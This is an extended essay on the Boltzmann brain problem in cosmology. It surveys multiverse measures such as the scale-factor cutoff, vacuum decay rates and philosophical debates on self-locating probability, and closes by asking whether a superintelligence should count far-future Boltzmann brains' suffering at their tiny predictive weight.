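*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) starts from the simplest explanation of dark energy, that empty space has a constant energy. Matter thins out as space expands but this energy doesn't, so in about another ten billion years it will be almost all that is left. Every place will then have a horizon around it, and no signal from beyond that horizon will ever arrive. In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that an observer inside such a horizon would detect faint heat, with a temperature proportional to the expansion rate. In our universe that temperature will be 2.3 × 10^−30 kelvin.

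Anything warm fluctuates. At temperature *T*, an object of mass *M* should appear by chance at a rate of roughly

rate ∝ e^(−*Mc*²/*kT*),

where *c* is the speed of light and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a one-kilogram brain in our universe, this comes to about e^(−10^69). It makes no difference whether we count per second or per billion years, because that changes the exponent by less than 40.

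The probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with its mass, so small fluctuations are overwhelmingly more common than large ones. A brain with your memories of the night sky needs about a kilogram of matter, while a real night sky needs far more. Almost every fluctuation that contains memories of stars is therefore a lone brain whose memories arose by chance. De Simone and colleagues require such a brain to last only about a second, long enough to make one more observation.

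The formation rate of Boltzmann brains depends enormously on what counts as a brain and where it forms. Other vacua may have more dark energy than ours, which would make their horizons smaller and warmer.

| What forms | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A solar system in which life then evolves | A vacuum with a horizon 10^12 metres away | e^(−10^85) |
| A one-kilogram brain | Our universe | e^(−10^69) |
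| A one-kilogram brain | A vacuum with a horizon 10^8 metres away, about the nearest that would not tear it apart | e^(−10^51) |
| A computer made of thin, hot gas | The most favourable vacuum | at most e^(−10^21) |
| The most compact computer that physics might allow | The most favourable vacuum | at most e^(−10^16) |

The last two rows assume that a computer could have human thoughts. De Simone and colleagues estimate that such a computer would need to store about 10^16 bits, because a brain has some 10^14 synapses and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 10^11 neurons each one connects to. They doubt that anything could reach the fastest rate. A careless definition can give absurd results. Their formula for gas computers suggests that thinking clouds 200 light-years in radius should be forming around us today, but background heat would drown out any signal inside such a cloud, so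 it couldn't compute anything.

### Why an endless future makes them the majority

A region as large as our horizon, followed as it expands, will only ever contain a finite number of ordinary observers, because the stars burn out. But its volume grows by a factor of e about every 6 billion years. After roughly 10^79 years, it will be large enough that we should expect a one-kilogram brain to have formed somewhere in it. A trillion years later, brains will be forming there about 10^74 times as often, and the rate will keep climbing. If our vacuum is completely stable, Boltzmann brains must eventually outnumber ordinary observers, and a lower rate per unit volume only delays this.

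The physicist Don Page concluded that our vacuum is probably unstable and will decay within about 20 billion years. It would have to decay about that fast to destroy space faster than expansion creates it. *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (2010) describes a way to avoid this conclusion. Empty space can also produce new inflating regions, each with its own big bang and its own ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers are then both infinitely numerous, and we can't say which are in the majority without a measure.

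### Does an undisturbed vacuum fluctuate?

All of this assumes that heat from a horizon behaves like heat in a gas, where molecules really do move around and occasionally form something unlikely. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that it often doesn't. They point out that physicists use the word "fluctuation" for three different things:

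- **Vacuum fluctuations** are a spread in the results that a measurement could give. Nothing need be changing.
- **Measurement-induced fluctuations** are the varying results that a device records when it measures a quantum system again and again.
- **Boltzmann fluctuations** are real changes over time in the detailed state of a system, like the movements of molecules in a gas.

Boddy and colleagues argue that a region of empty, expanding space settles into a state that doesn't change, and a brain can't form unless something changes. A thermometer in that space would register heat, but there are no thermometers there, and any we left behind would eventually come into balance with their surroundings. Only a small, finite number of brains could form before the region stopped changing.

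This argument requires the region to belong to a system with infinitely many independent quantum states. If the region and its horizon form a closed system with a finite number of states, as some physicists infer from black holes, the system keeps returning close to earlier states instead of settling down, and Boltzmann brains keep forming. If the region can decay into a vacuum with exactly zero energy, the number of states may be infinite, in which case the argument works. Boddy and colleagues stress that their results depend crucially on their choice of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

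Their solution would also make eternal inflation much less common than most cosmologists think. If an undisturbed vacuum doesn't fluctuate, it can't jump to a higher energy, and fluctuations can't push the field that drives inflation back up its potential. Someone who uses this argument to rule out Boltzmann brains may also lose one of the main reasons for believing in an infinite universe.

Some physicists reach the Boltzmann brain problem differently, by arguing that far more possible states of the universe contain isolated brains than brains on planets. They assume that a state is equally typical at all times. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that this is the wrong way to count if certain rescalings of the universe make no physical difference, because states with brains may then be more likely where gravity has already formed stars and planets.

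### The scale-factor cutoff: brains against decay

Even if Boltzmann brains form, a measure can keep them a minority of observers. The scale-factor cutoff does so if the vacuum decays faster than it produces Boltzmann brains.

Let one growth time be the time in which lengths grow by a factor of e. In a horizon-sized volume, let *κ*_BB be the expected number of brains per growth time and *κ*_decay the chance that the vacuum decays in that time. After *t* growth times, a pocket has e^(3*t*) times its original volume and makes brains that much faster. But the cutoff gives each of those brains only e^(−3*t*) times the weight, so the two factors cancel. What remains is the share of the volume that has not yet decayed, e^(−*κ*_decay *t*). The total weight of the brains is therefore

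∫ *κ*_BB e^(−*κ*_decay *t*) d*t* from 0 to ∞ = *κ*_BB / *κ*_decay.

Ordinary observers all live early in the pocket's history, and we can treat their total weight as 1. That sounds reckless, since life might be extremely rare. But De Simone and colleagues note that even a chance of 10^−1000 of life evolving in a region like ours would be negligible beside the other numbers. So the condition is

*κ*_BB < *κ*_decay.

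Our vacuum probably passes. If supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles, fails at the energies physicists usually assume, De Simone and colleagues put the lower limit on the decay rate between e^(−10^60) and e^(−10^56). That is far faster than e^(−10^69). A brain would have to weigh less than about a microgram to form faster than the slowest of these decays.

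However, every vacuum has to decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. String theory may allow 10^500 vacua, and the brains from a single one that fails could outweigh all the ordinary observers everywhere. In one well-studied class of string models, each vacuum decays at a rate of at least e^(−10^22). That minimum is higher than the rate at which any brain made of ordinary matter would form, but lower than the rates for the gas computer, e^(−10^21), and the compact computer, e^(−10^16). These vacua may still pass, because the comparison uses the slowest possible decay and the fastest possible brain formation.

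The longest-lived vacuum must meet a stricter condition. It fills nearly all of space at late times, and new pockets with ordinary observers come from it only by a rare jump to higher energy. Its brains must therefore form more slowly than these jumps happen. The jumps happen at a rate of about e^(−*S*), where *S* is the vacuum's entropy. For a vacuum like ours, *S* is about 10^122, so brains that form at a rate of e^(−10^69) would appear far more often than the jumps. The vacuum therefore probably passes only if it cannot make brains at all. De Simone and colleagues find this plausible because the longest-lived vacuum probably has very little energy and almost exact supersymmetry, which would make complex structures such as atoms unlikely to hold together.

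The scale-factor cutoff would also fail if stable empty space with exactly zero energy could produce Boltzmann brains at any rate, however low. The thermal estimate falls to zero there, because such space has no horizon and so no heat, but De Simone and colleagues can't exclude other processes. They conclude that Boltzmann brains don't rule out the measure, but that the situation is uncertain. It is still uncertain, since Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, report only that the ratio is finite and could be large or small.

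### How the other measures do

The proper-time cutoff passes easily, because it gives practically no weight to brains in the distant future, but the youngness paradox refutes it anyway.

The causal patch leads to much the same condition as the scale-factor cutoff. Once dark energy takes over, a patch stays about as large as one horizon. It produces *κ*_BB brains per growth time and lasts about 1/*κ*_decay growth times, for a total of about *κ*_BB/*κ*_decay brains. If the worldline starts in the longest-lived vacuum, it usually spends a very long time there before any jump to higher energy, so that vacuum must be unable to produce brains. If the worldline starts elsewhere, the problem may not arise. De Simone and colleagues consider this dependence on the starting point unattractive, because eternal inflation settles into the same late-time pattern wherever it begins.

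The stationary measure can also avoid the problem, but its trouble with the lumpiness of the early universe remains.

The older pocket-based measures appear to fail because they count each pocket's entire empty future. To fix this, Vilenkin (2006) suggests in *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* that the weight of each kind of pocket should account for random vacuum fluctuations. The count inside each pocket would then include only observers who arise from what happens after such a fluctuation, for example a big bang. This removes the problem of Boltzmann brains, but mainly by leaving them out of the count.

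Page has proposed measures based on the *density* of observers at each time, so that a larger universe doesn't automatically get more weight. The sum over an endless future would still be infinite, so in one version he also multiplies the density by 1/(1 + *t*²), with *t* in the smallest natural unit of time. This makes the total finite and gives very little weight to the remote future, where the Boltzmann brains are.

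The test counts heavily against measures that give full weight to an endless empty future. Under the test, the choice between the others depends on decay rates that nobody can yet measure, so it doesn't select a single one.

### The argument from an orderly world

The test works only if we should reject a theory under which most observers are Boltzmann brains. One argument for rejecting it treats our experience as ordinary evidence. Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, says that the probabilities each theory assigns to all possible observations must sum to 1. If Boltzmann brains dominate, most of this probability goes to jumbled experiences, because random brains are seldom orderly, and very little is left for an experience like reading this page.

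Suppose, with invented numbers, that theory A gives orderly experience a probability of 90% and theory B gives it one in a billion. Even if we first thought B was a thousand times as likely as A, a single orderly experience should make us think A is 900,000 times as likely as B.

In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad points out that nobody has defined "disorderly" precisely, and that the argument assumes fluctuations have no strong bias toward orderly experiences. Also, if you consider only the Boltzmann brains that share your exact current state of mind, all of them are having an orderly experience, so yours doesn't show that you aren't one of them. De Simone and colleagues answer that your world continues, whereas nearly all those brains would see theirs dissolve within moments.

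The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki raise a more basic, philosophical objection. They argue that all we know for certain is that our data occur at least once. If two theories imply this, the data can't favour either, however many Boltzmann brains one of them predicts. They call it a "selection fallacy" to treat ourselves as a random pick from all observers, because no such pick took place. In their example, it would be absurd to reject a theory that predicts a huge population of intelligent beings on Jupiter just because humans would then be untypical.

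Azhar and colleagues reply that science never limits itself to what is certain. Suppose one urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball. The chance that you chose the first urn is 1/5. But if you use only the certain fact that your urn contains at least one white ball, which is true of both urns, the chance stays at 1/2. Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion about Jupiter is absurd, but they don't assume that we are typical of all intelligent beings. They ask an observer to reason as if picked at random only from observers in the same "subjective state", meaning those who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. We already know that we don't live on Jupiter, so beings who know that they do aren't in our group.

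Hartle and Srednicki would let scientists test a theory together with an assumption about where in the universe we are. One could then accept a theory that predicts many Boltzmann brains and assume that we live near a big bang. Azhar and colleagues object that this could save almost any theory. If a theory predicts the wrong temperature for the cosmic background radiation, some observers in a large enough universe will still measure the right one by chance, and we could assume that we are among them. This objection is strong against anyone who allows *every* such assumption, but weaker against someone who allows only the assumption that our senses and memories generally work.

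### Is there a right answer to "which one am I?"

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Adlam disputes the rule that Azhar and colleagues rely on. If you wake up without a clock, your guess about the time can reflect the bodily process that determined when you woke. Now suppose Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and wonders whether he is the original or the copy. All the physical facts are fixed, and no process placed "him" in one body or the other. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty, and argues that reason doesn't require any particular credence here, not even 50%. Whether you are a Boltzmann brain, in a world that contains both you and your duplicates, is the same kind of question.

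The usual defence of equal credences is that people who hold them win more bets. Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from Vilenkin, in which 80% of the people at a conference wear white hats, the rest wear black ones, and nobody can see their own. If everyone bets that their hat is white, 80% win, compared with about half if everyone bets at random. Adlam replies that the bet only reflects a goal, because betting on white is best if you want as many people as possible to win, but nothing forces you to want that.

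Another example from Azhar and colleagues challenges Adlam's distinction. Five clones wake up in rooms numbered in the order in which they were made. Each also has a second number from 1 to 5, assigned by a random draw. A clone's uncertainty about the room number is purely self-locating, while the second number came from an ordinary chance process. If every clone is copied five times again, and so on for 100 rounds, each clone at the end has two lists of 100 numbers. Nobody could tell from the lists which came from the rooms and which from the draws, even by comparing all 5^100 pairs. If a clone wins $10 for each right guess and loses $1 for each wrong one, 99.77% of the clones make money overall on either list.

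So it is hard to see why a clone should trust probability for one list and not the other. Adlam could still say that both bets are good only for someone who wants most clones to do well. If so, someone's credence about which copy they are would already partly express whose success they care about.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) presents the more radical view that you are a state of mind, which exists in every brain that shares it, and that asking which of those brains you are is a category mistake. On this view, you can only ask whether your next experience will be ordinary or a sudden collapse into hot chaos. Answering that still requires some way of weighting the two continuations. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes weighting them by simplicity. It argues that observers who do so will consider themselves ordinary even in a universe full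 of Boltzmann brains, so the number of such brains is no reason to reject a theory.

### The argument from self-undermining belief

The physicist Sean Carroll, who helped make the argument about undisturbed vacua, thinks nobody could have good reason to believe a theory that predicts a universe full of Boltzmann brains, though he doesn't think our data refute it. Suppose astronomy persuades you of such a theory. You then conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain has never done any astronomy, and its memories of telescopes are noise. You therefore have no reason to believe the theory, or to think you are a Boltzmann brain. Once you trust your memories again, the astronomy persuades you again. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable and suggests giving them a prior probability of zero or close to it.

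Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, agrees that this reasoning can't make it rational to believe that you are a Boltzmann brain, but he thinks people dismiss the challenge too soon. If your evidence seems to support a theory that would make that evidence worthless, you have reason to suspect that something is wrong with the evidence. You might be badly mistaken about what scientists have found, or deluded in some other way. The instability then threatens our trust in cosmology itself, and ruling out Boltzmann brains isn't enough to remove that threat.

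Azhar and colleagues agree with Carroll's main point but object to setting the prior to zero, since a theory's being useless doesn't make it improbable. Their own argument compares two theories. Under T₁, everyone in your subjective state is an ordinary observer. Under T₂, only a tiny fraction *q* are, and the rest are Boltzmann brains. If both theories start with a probability of 1/2, there are four possibilities:

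| | You are an ordinary observer | You are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ is true | 1/2 | 0 |
| T₂ is true | *q*/2 | (1 − *q*)/2 |

If *q* is extremely small, only two of these possibilities matter. Either T₁ is true and you can do science, or T₂ is true and you can't. There is practically no chance that T₂ is true *and* you are in a position to use it. Scientists should therefore ignore T₂, even though they haven't shown it to be false.

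In the table, the probability of T₂ is 1/2 at both the start and the end. The argument therefore gives physicists a good reason to work on other theories, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think that the universe contains few Boltzmann brains. Page's argument would lower the probability of T₂, and he holds that ordinary reasoning from evidence is enough. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because a Boltzmann brain couldn't trust itself to follow the reasoning.

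### Would a Boltzmann brain feel anything?

Saad notices that physicists are changing their theories to avoid a problem that comes partly from philosophy. Physics predicts lumps of matter in certain arrangements, but not whether they are conscious. To get from many brains to many *experiences* like yours, one has to assume that two brains in the same internal state must have the same experience.

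Saad proposes rejecting this assumption. On his view, experience also depends on what lies outside the brain, so the Boltzmann duplicate of an ordinary conscious brain is not conscious. This would remove the problem, because you are having an experience and so can't be a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

Fluctuations will occasionally produce brains complete with bodies and some surroundings, and in an endless future these creatures could also outnumber us. Requiring a body and surroundings for consciousness therefore doesn't exclude them. To do so, Saad sketches a theory on which each experience depends directly on the state of the entire universe. He admits that the laws linking matter to mind would then need suspiciously fine adjustment. Most people will find it easier to believe that the vacuum decays than that their experiences depend on distant galaxies. But nobody knows which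 physical systems are conscious, so Saad's weaker point still holds that the test of measures depends on an unproven claim about minds.

### Trusting yourself more than your duplicates

One could instead accept that Boltzmann brains are conscious and outnumber us, and still be confident of not being one. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, explores this option under the name Center Bias. A "center" is a person at a particular time, and the view gives less probability to centers who are massively deceived than to others in the same world.

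They motivate it by considering why we may trust our senses. Some philosophers say that we must, because we couldn't inquire into anything otherwise. That is a reason to trust yourself, but not to think that most other people are free from delusion. But if you must give equal credence to being any of your duplicates, you can't trust your own senses without also thinking that most of your duplicates are free from delusion.

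But the bias interferes with the probabilities of ordinary chance events. Suppose there is one person on Monday, who is not deceived and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deceived person is born on Tuesday; if tails, an undeceived one. Suppose also that the bias gives a deceived person a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. If it is Monday, you should surely think that heads and tails are equally likely, so each of those two possibilities gets 1 unit. Tuesday after tails also gets 1 unit, and Tuesday after heads gets 0.1. Before you take any evidence into account, including what day it is, heads has 1.1 units out of 3.1, or about 35% rather than 50%, because the person born after heads would be deceived.

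The bias would also have to be enormous. A factor of ten would make almost no difference if Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by e^(10^60), and no fixed factor above zero is enough if the ratio is infinite. Dogramaci and colleagues set infinite populations aside, noting that equal credences may not yield a verdict if there are infinitely many observers of both kinds. Comparing the two populations in an eternally inflating universe therefore requires a measure. A cutoff already gives late observers less weight than early ones, but this bias depends on when they live, not on whether they are deceived.

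### Brains with little weight still exist

Whether Boltzmann brains exist depends on how long dark energy lasts, how fast vacua decay and whether an undisturbed vacuum fluctuates, not on the measure. Suppose the scale-factor cutoff is correct and every vacuum decays a million times faster than it makes brains. An eternally inflating universe would still contain infinitely many brains, but they would have about a millionth of the weight of ordinary observers, so they wouldn't undermine our predictions.

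Physicists who reject a measure because Boltzmann brains dominate it have learned that its weights make bad predictions, but not that the brains feel nothing or that a second of agony is less bad in one of them than in a hospital patient. Only a view like Saad's would exclude the brains from both ethics and prediction, at least for those who think that only conscious beings matter.

This could matter in practice to a superintelligence that could destroy space itself, which Sandberg and Manheim thought was the one case where Boltzmann brains might affect a choice. The superintelligence would have to decide whether to give those brains only the tiny weight that keeps its predictions accurate, or as much concern as anyone else who suffers for a second.

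## Whether weights for prediction can also weigh value

Whether a superintelligence may count a distant Boltzmann brain's pain at its tiny predictive weight depends on what the weight stands for. Suppose a measure assigns a weight of 0.001 to all lives of a certain kind. There are three ways to read this number:

1. **A physical fact.** Lives of this kind make up a thousandth of all the experience there is, whether or not anyone ever reasons about it.
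2. **Part of a rational agent's prior beliefs.** Before you take into account any evidence about who you are, you should think there is a 0.1% chance that you are living such a life.
3. **An expression of what an agent cares about.** You give all lives of this kind together a thousandth of your concern.

On the first reading, people who use a different measure are wrong about the universe. On the second, they may know every physical fact but reason badly. On the third, they have different values and need not be mistaken about anything.

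Tegmark holds the first reading and thinks physicists must find nature's one correct measure. The cryptographer Wei Dai compares all three readings in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, along with a fourth on which only one possible world is real and probabilities are beliefs about which one. Dai objects mainly that the weights look arbitrary on every reading. Before you have observed anything, you have no information to justify unequal weights, but infinitely many worlds can't all have equal weight. Dai leans toward the third reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

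### A measure as a starting point for belief

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, work out the second reading. They begin with a hotel where you and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms. You remember that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is, and you think both are equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours is red. As with the urns, your evidence is what *you* drew. You were 20 times as likely to get a red room if 20 rooms are red as if only one is, so you should now be about 95% sure that 20 are.

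Rational beliefs, on this account, are what you get by updating your priors on all your evidence, including evidence about who and where you are. The priors therefore need to cover such questions too. If there are finitely many observers, Dorr and Arntzenius propose that

*C*(I am *F* | *H*) = the expected share of all observers' time that is *F*, given *H*.

Here *C* is your prior, *H* describes the world as a whole, and *F* is a property such as having a red room.

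In an infinite world this share is undefined, so a measure has to replace it. Suppose black and white houses cover an endless plain like the squares of a chessboard, with one person locked in each. You naturally seem to have a 1/2 chance of being in a black house, and counting people within ever larger circles gives the same answer. But the same people could also be listed so that every third one is in a black house. If your beliefs had to fit every such list, the chance would have to be 1/3, 1/2 and every other fraction at once. You could avoid this contradiction only by being certain that there are finitely many observers. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that beliefs need not fit every list, much as Carlsmith gives up anonymity in ethics. They prefer the circles because they are simple, while the rival lists require ever longer jumps around the plain.

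Sometimes two simple methods disagree. Imagine an endless road with a wall across it. West of the wall the houses are 100 metres apart, and east of it they are 10 kilometres apart. If you count the people within a growing distance of the wall, your chance of living in the west is 100/101. If you add one house on each side at a time, it is 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius would average the methods and give simpler ones more say:

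*C*(I am *F* | *H*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *μ*ᵢ(*F*),

where each *μ*ᵢ is a simple measure, the *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *H* is detailed enough to settle every *μ*ᵢ(*F*). With equal weights, the chance of living in the west is about 75%.

This explains what cosmologists do when a measure fails. Suppose the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs start with equal weight. The proper-time cutoff makes our reading of the background temperature extremely unlikely, so after the reading the scale-factor cutoff has nearly all the weight. Physicists would therefore have reason to reject eternal inflation only if every reasonably simple measure made our evidence that unlikely, not just one. Tegmark has called the measure problem "the greatest crisis facing physics today", but Dorr and Arntzenius think it gives us no reason to doubt that the universe is infinite.

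Carroll raises the same objection that Hartle and Srednicki raised with beings on Jupiter, but his example is a theory on which ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that if all observers live either there or on Earth, the fact that we aren't lizards would count against this theory. They compare it to a theory on which creatures like us nearly always have DNA with three or more base pairs. Finding that ours has two would count against that theory, and it is hard to see why finding that we lack scales should be different.

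The blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* offers a better answer. We already know from the name "Tau Ceti" that the lizards live somewhere else, so the theory never made it likely that we would be lizards. This answer works for Carroll's example, but not for a theory that specifies only how often lizards evolve.

### Is there a correct measure to discover?

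Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to believe that any fact about nature singles out one measure. A physicist might think that there is such a fact, and that it probably singles out a simple measure. If we remove all the physicist's beliefs about this fact and leave every other probability unchanged, we are left with a weighted average of simple measures, as in the formula above. This average leads to the same predictions about what telescopes will show.

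If we define the correct measure more modestly, as the simple measure that best fits the speaker's own evidence, then which measure is correct depends on who is speaking. A Boltzmann brain's evidence may fit a different measure from ours, so "the scale-factor cutoff is correct" could be true when a physicist says it and false when the brain does.

Anyone who hopes to derive moral weights from physics faces a serious problem if the correct measure varies from one observer to another, because the measure then can't by itself determine how much each observer's suffering matters.

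### The case for one set of weights

There is still a good argument for using the same weights for both purposes. A selfish agent who wants a pleasant future has to weigh its possible futures by how strongly it should expect each one. If it weighs its own experiences this way, weighing other people's differently seems odd.

The argument is clearest in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, equal to what textbooks call the probability of that result. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that someone who accepts this picture isn't uncertain about what will happen, because all the results will. For such a person, the weights measure how much to care about each future branch. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008)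 points out that if the weights measure how much to care about your own future selves, they should also measure how much to care about anyone's welfare.

Suppose a treatment depends on a quantum event. The patient recovers in branches with 99% of the weight and gets worse in the other 1%. You would probably take the treatment yourself. It would be strange to refuse it for a friend because one version of the friend recovers and another gets worse, as if the two counted equally.

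Dai also argues from fairness. If people had to agree on a rule before they knew who they were, each would want it to weigh every life by the chance of turning out to live it, which is that life's predictive weight.

### Two people in a small world

Bostrom gave a counterexample to using the same weights for prediction and value in an exchange with Dai under an essay by AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. He found it plausible to use the same weights for both when dealing with quantum branches. But in a small, ordinary world with just two very similar observers, each should assign a probability of 1/2 to being either one, yet each seems to have a moral weight of 1.

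If both have a welfare of 10, the predictive weights give

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 10 = 10,

which is also the value of a world with only one such person. Creating the second person would add nothing. Bostrom asked whether Dai really meant to defend average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of the people in it.

Dai replied by changing the probabilities. If a world with two observers and a world with one are otherwise equally likely, you should think there is a 2/3 chance that you are in the first. Each of the three possible people then has a weight of 1/3, so they all count equally. But this rule favours worlds with more observers before we have any evidence about them. Dorr and Arntzenius object that if the universe is finite, we would already have to be confident that life evolves easily, because more observers would exist if it did.

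Dai thinks this bias is limited if the weights depend on simplicity, because the combined weight of the people in a world can't exceed the world's own weight. But such a limit partly brings back Bostrom's problem, because once a world is crowded enough, another person adds almost nothing to the total weight.

The problem in the example comes from requiring the predictive weights to add up to 1 however many people there are. The example doesn't show that the *ratios* between the weights are wrong, because the two observers count equally for both prediction and value. In a finite world we can drop the requirement and count each person as 1, but we can't do this in an infinite world.

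Anyone who uses one set of weights for both prediction and value must apply it only once. Dai imagines two universes with one observer each, where the second observer has twice the weight of the first. You win a prize if you correctly guess which universe you are in. Guessing the second is twice as good as guessing the first. But if you reason that the second is twice as likely and that winning there matters twice as much, you will think it is four times as good. A superintelligence could make a much larger error this way. If it used the scale-factor cutoff's weight for a life a trillion years from now as both a probability and a moral weight, it would multiply 10^−74 by itself and get 10^−148.

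### Where the argument from selfishness fails

A selfish agent may not have to follow the predictive weights. *One world versus many* (2009) describes several people who face a branching future and ignore the weights. One treats all branches equally. Another, a "future self elitist", mainly wants the best possible version of their future self to exist somewhere and cares little about the mediocre ones. This preference is much like presence-or-absence fanaticism applied to a single life. It may be unwise, but it is hard to show that it is irrational. Greaves concedes that people who accept many worlds may have to take the weighting rule more or less as a basic principle.

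*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* makes a related objection, that the argument for the weights assumes everything an agent values happens inside some branch. But a rational agent could also value features of all the branches taken together. A mother might want there to be no branch at all in which her child starves, and if there were one, its small weight would do little to reassure her.

The argument is also stronger for branches than for the rest of an infinite universe, because branches contain your own future selves, whereas a stranger in another pocket universe isn't one of your possible futures.

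If the AI used its predictive weights as moral weights, it would have to take them from its priors, before it updates on evidence about itself. By the time it acts, it knows that it isn't a hospital patient, so its credence that it is one is practically zero, but the patient's pain obviously counts. Dai's argument from fairness also requires using the priors.

On Dorr and Arntzenius's account, however, those priors still include the measures that later fail. If the proper-time cutoff starts with a tenth of the weight, about a tenth of the AI's concern would go to observers in extremely young pockets, most of them Boltzmann babies. The evidence against the cutoff is that we aren't among those observers, which is no reason to care less about them. So the AI has to choose between priors that include a refuted measure and updated weights that favour observers like itself.

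A measure for prediction also needs a rule about who counts as an observer. Dorr and Arntzenius think reasonable people can choose different rules, and might exclude creatures whose minds are alien enough. They note that the exact rule doesn't seem to affect any comparison of theories that has come up in physics. In ethics, though, the rule could determine whether anyone tries to relieve those creatures' pain.

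### When belief already depends on value

Belief and value are hard to separate if we define beliefs by bets. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* explains why using the well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes up, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

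Suppose she can choose between two offers at each waking. The first gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The second gives her one if an independent random draw with success probability *p* succeeds. We can define her credence in heads as the *p* at which she likes both offers equally. The first offer gives her half a piece of chocolate on average.

If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the second offer is worth

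1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × 2*p* = 3*p*/2,

so *p* is 1/3. But suppose she thinks that having exactly the same experience twice is no better than having it once. After tails, she then cares only about getting at least one chocolate, and the second offer is worth

1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²].

This equals 1/2 when *p* is about 0.38. Her credence in heads depends on what she thinks a repeated experience is worth.

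This weakens the main argument for a single set of weights, though its defenders might welcome it as a sign that prediction and value belong together. We can't use the predictive weights to find out what copies are worth if we need to know that before we can define the weights.

### A Boltzmann brain in pain

Suppose a Boltzmann brain will form a trillion years from now and spend one second in agony. A superintelligence can prevent this, but only by causing a hospital patient one second of mild discomfort today. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the brain's weight is about 10^−74 times the patient's. Should the superintelligence let the brain suffer for that reason?

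On the first reading, a weight for prediction should also weigh value. One objection is that a brain in the same state hurts just as much when its weight is low. But a defender can reply that the weight counts experiences and doesn't describe what they are like. Two people in pain matter more than one, although neither feels twice the pain. This is a good reply if there is a physical fact about how much of each experience exists. But then a whole brain in agony, if its weight were low enough, would have to contain almost none of the world's agony, and nobody has explained what physical fact could make that true.

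On the second reading, the low weight means only that the pain is very unlikely to be yours. That gives you a reason not to worry about suffering it yourself, but it doesn't imply that the pain matters less unless we add a moral premise, such as Dai's argument from fairness.

On the third reading, the pain matters less *to this AI* because the AI cares less about it. Another AI with the same knowledge of physics could choose to prevent it.

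The second reading needs the fewest doubtful assumptions, so the low weight alone doesn't justify leaving the brain to suffer. That weight depends only on the date. If a Boltzmann brain formed in the next room today, it would have the same weight as the patient, while an ordinary child born a trillion years from now would have the same tiny weight as the far-future brain. Many people who would ignore Boltzmann brains would not want to ignore the child.

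One reader of Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* notes that you could decide Boltzmann brains don't matter much to you without adopting any measure of caring. That would protect the child, but you would need a reason to treat two equal pains differently.

Giving every Boltzmann brain full weight would bring back the infinite totals that led to paralysis. An AI that can affect the distant future therefore needs weights of some kind, but it can't infer which weights are fair from how well a measure predicts astronomical observations.

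### Weights as preferences

Greaves interprets weights as how much an agent cares about each quantum branch. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant extends this interpretation to all mathematically possible worlds, which he thinks exist equally. He cares more about worlds with simple laws, a preference similar to UDASSA's weighting of observer-moments by simplicity.

This need not change how anyone acts. An agent usually picks the act *a* with the highest

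Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of world *w* and *u*(*a*, *w*) is how good the result of *a* would be there. Only the product matters. If one person thinks a world is twice as *likely* as another and a second person cares twice as *much* about it, they will make the same choices. Garrabrant even explains expectation this way. To expect rain is to prepare for it, and you prepare for it because you care about the worlds where it rains.

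Caring only about the worlds where you win the lottery is different from wanting to win it. People who gave the other worlds no weight would be content to let nearly all versions of themselves and their families go bankrupt, and hardly anyone has such values. This answers the worry that an agent could justify anything by caring about convenient worlds. When a reader suggested adopting a "wishful thinking" prior, Dai replied that we don't do so for the same reason that we don't change our goals to make everything count as infinitely good.

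A critic in the comments on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) imagined someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a big enough universe, infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems that have such a teapot. The believer could claim to care more about those copies, and so act as if the teapot were here. Garrabrant admitted that there is no objective difference between this and his own view. He answered that, from his own perspective, simple worlds really are more important, just as killing really is bad and would still be bad if he changed his mind about it.

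The critic also imagined two groups of physicists who rank theories by simplicity in different ways and so disagree about what a huge particle collider will find. On Garrabrant's view, their disagreement is about ethics, and the experiment can't settle it. The losing side can say they turned out to live in a complicated world and never predicted otherwise.

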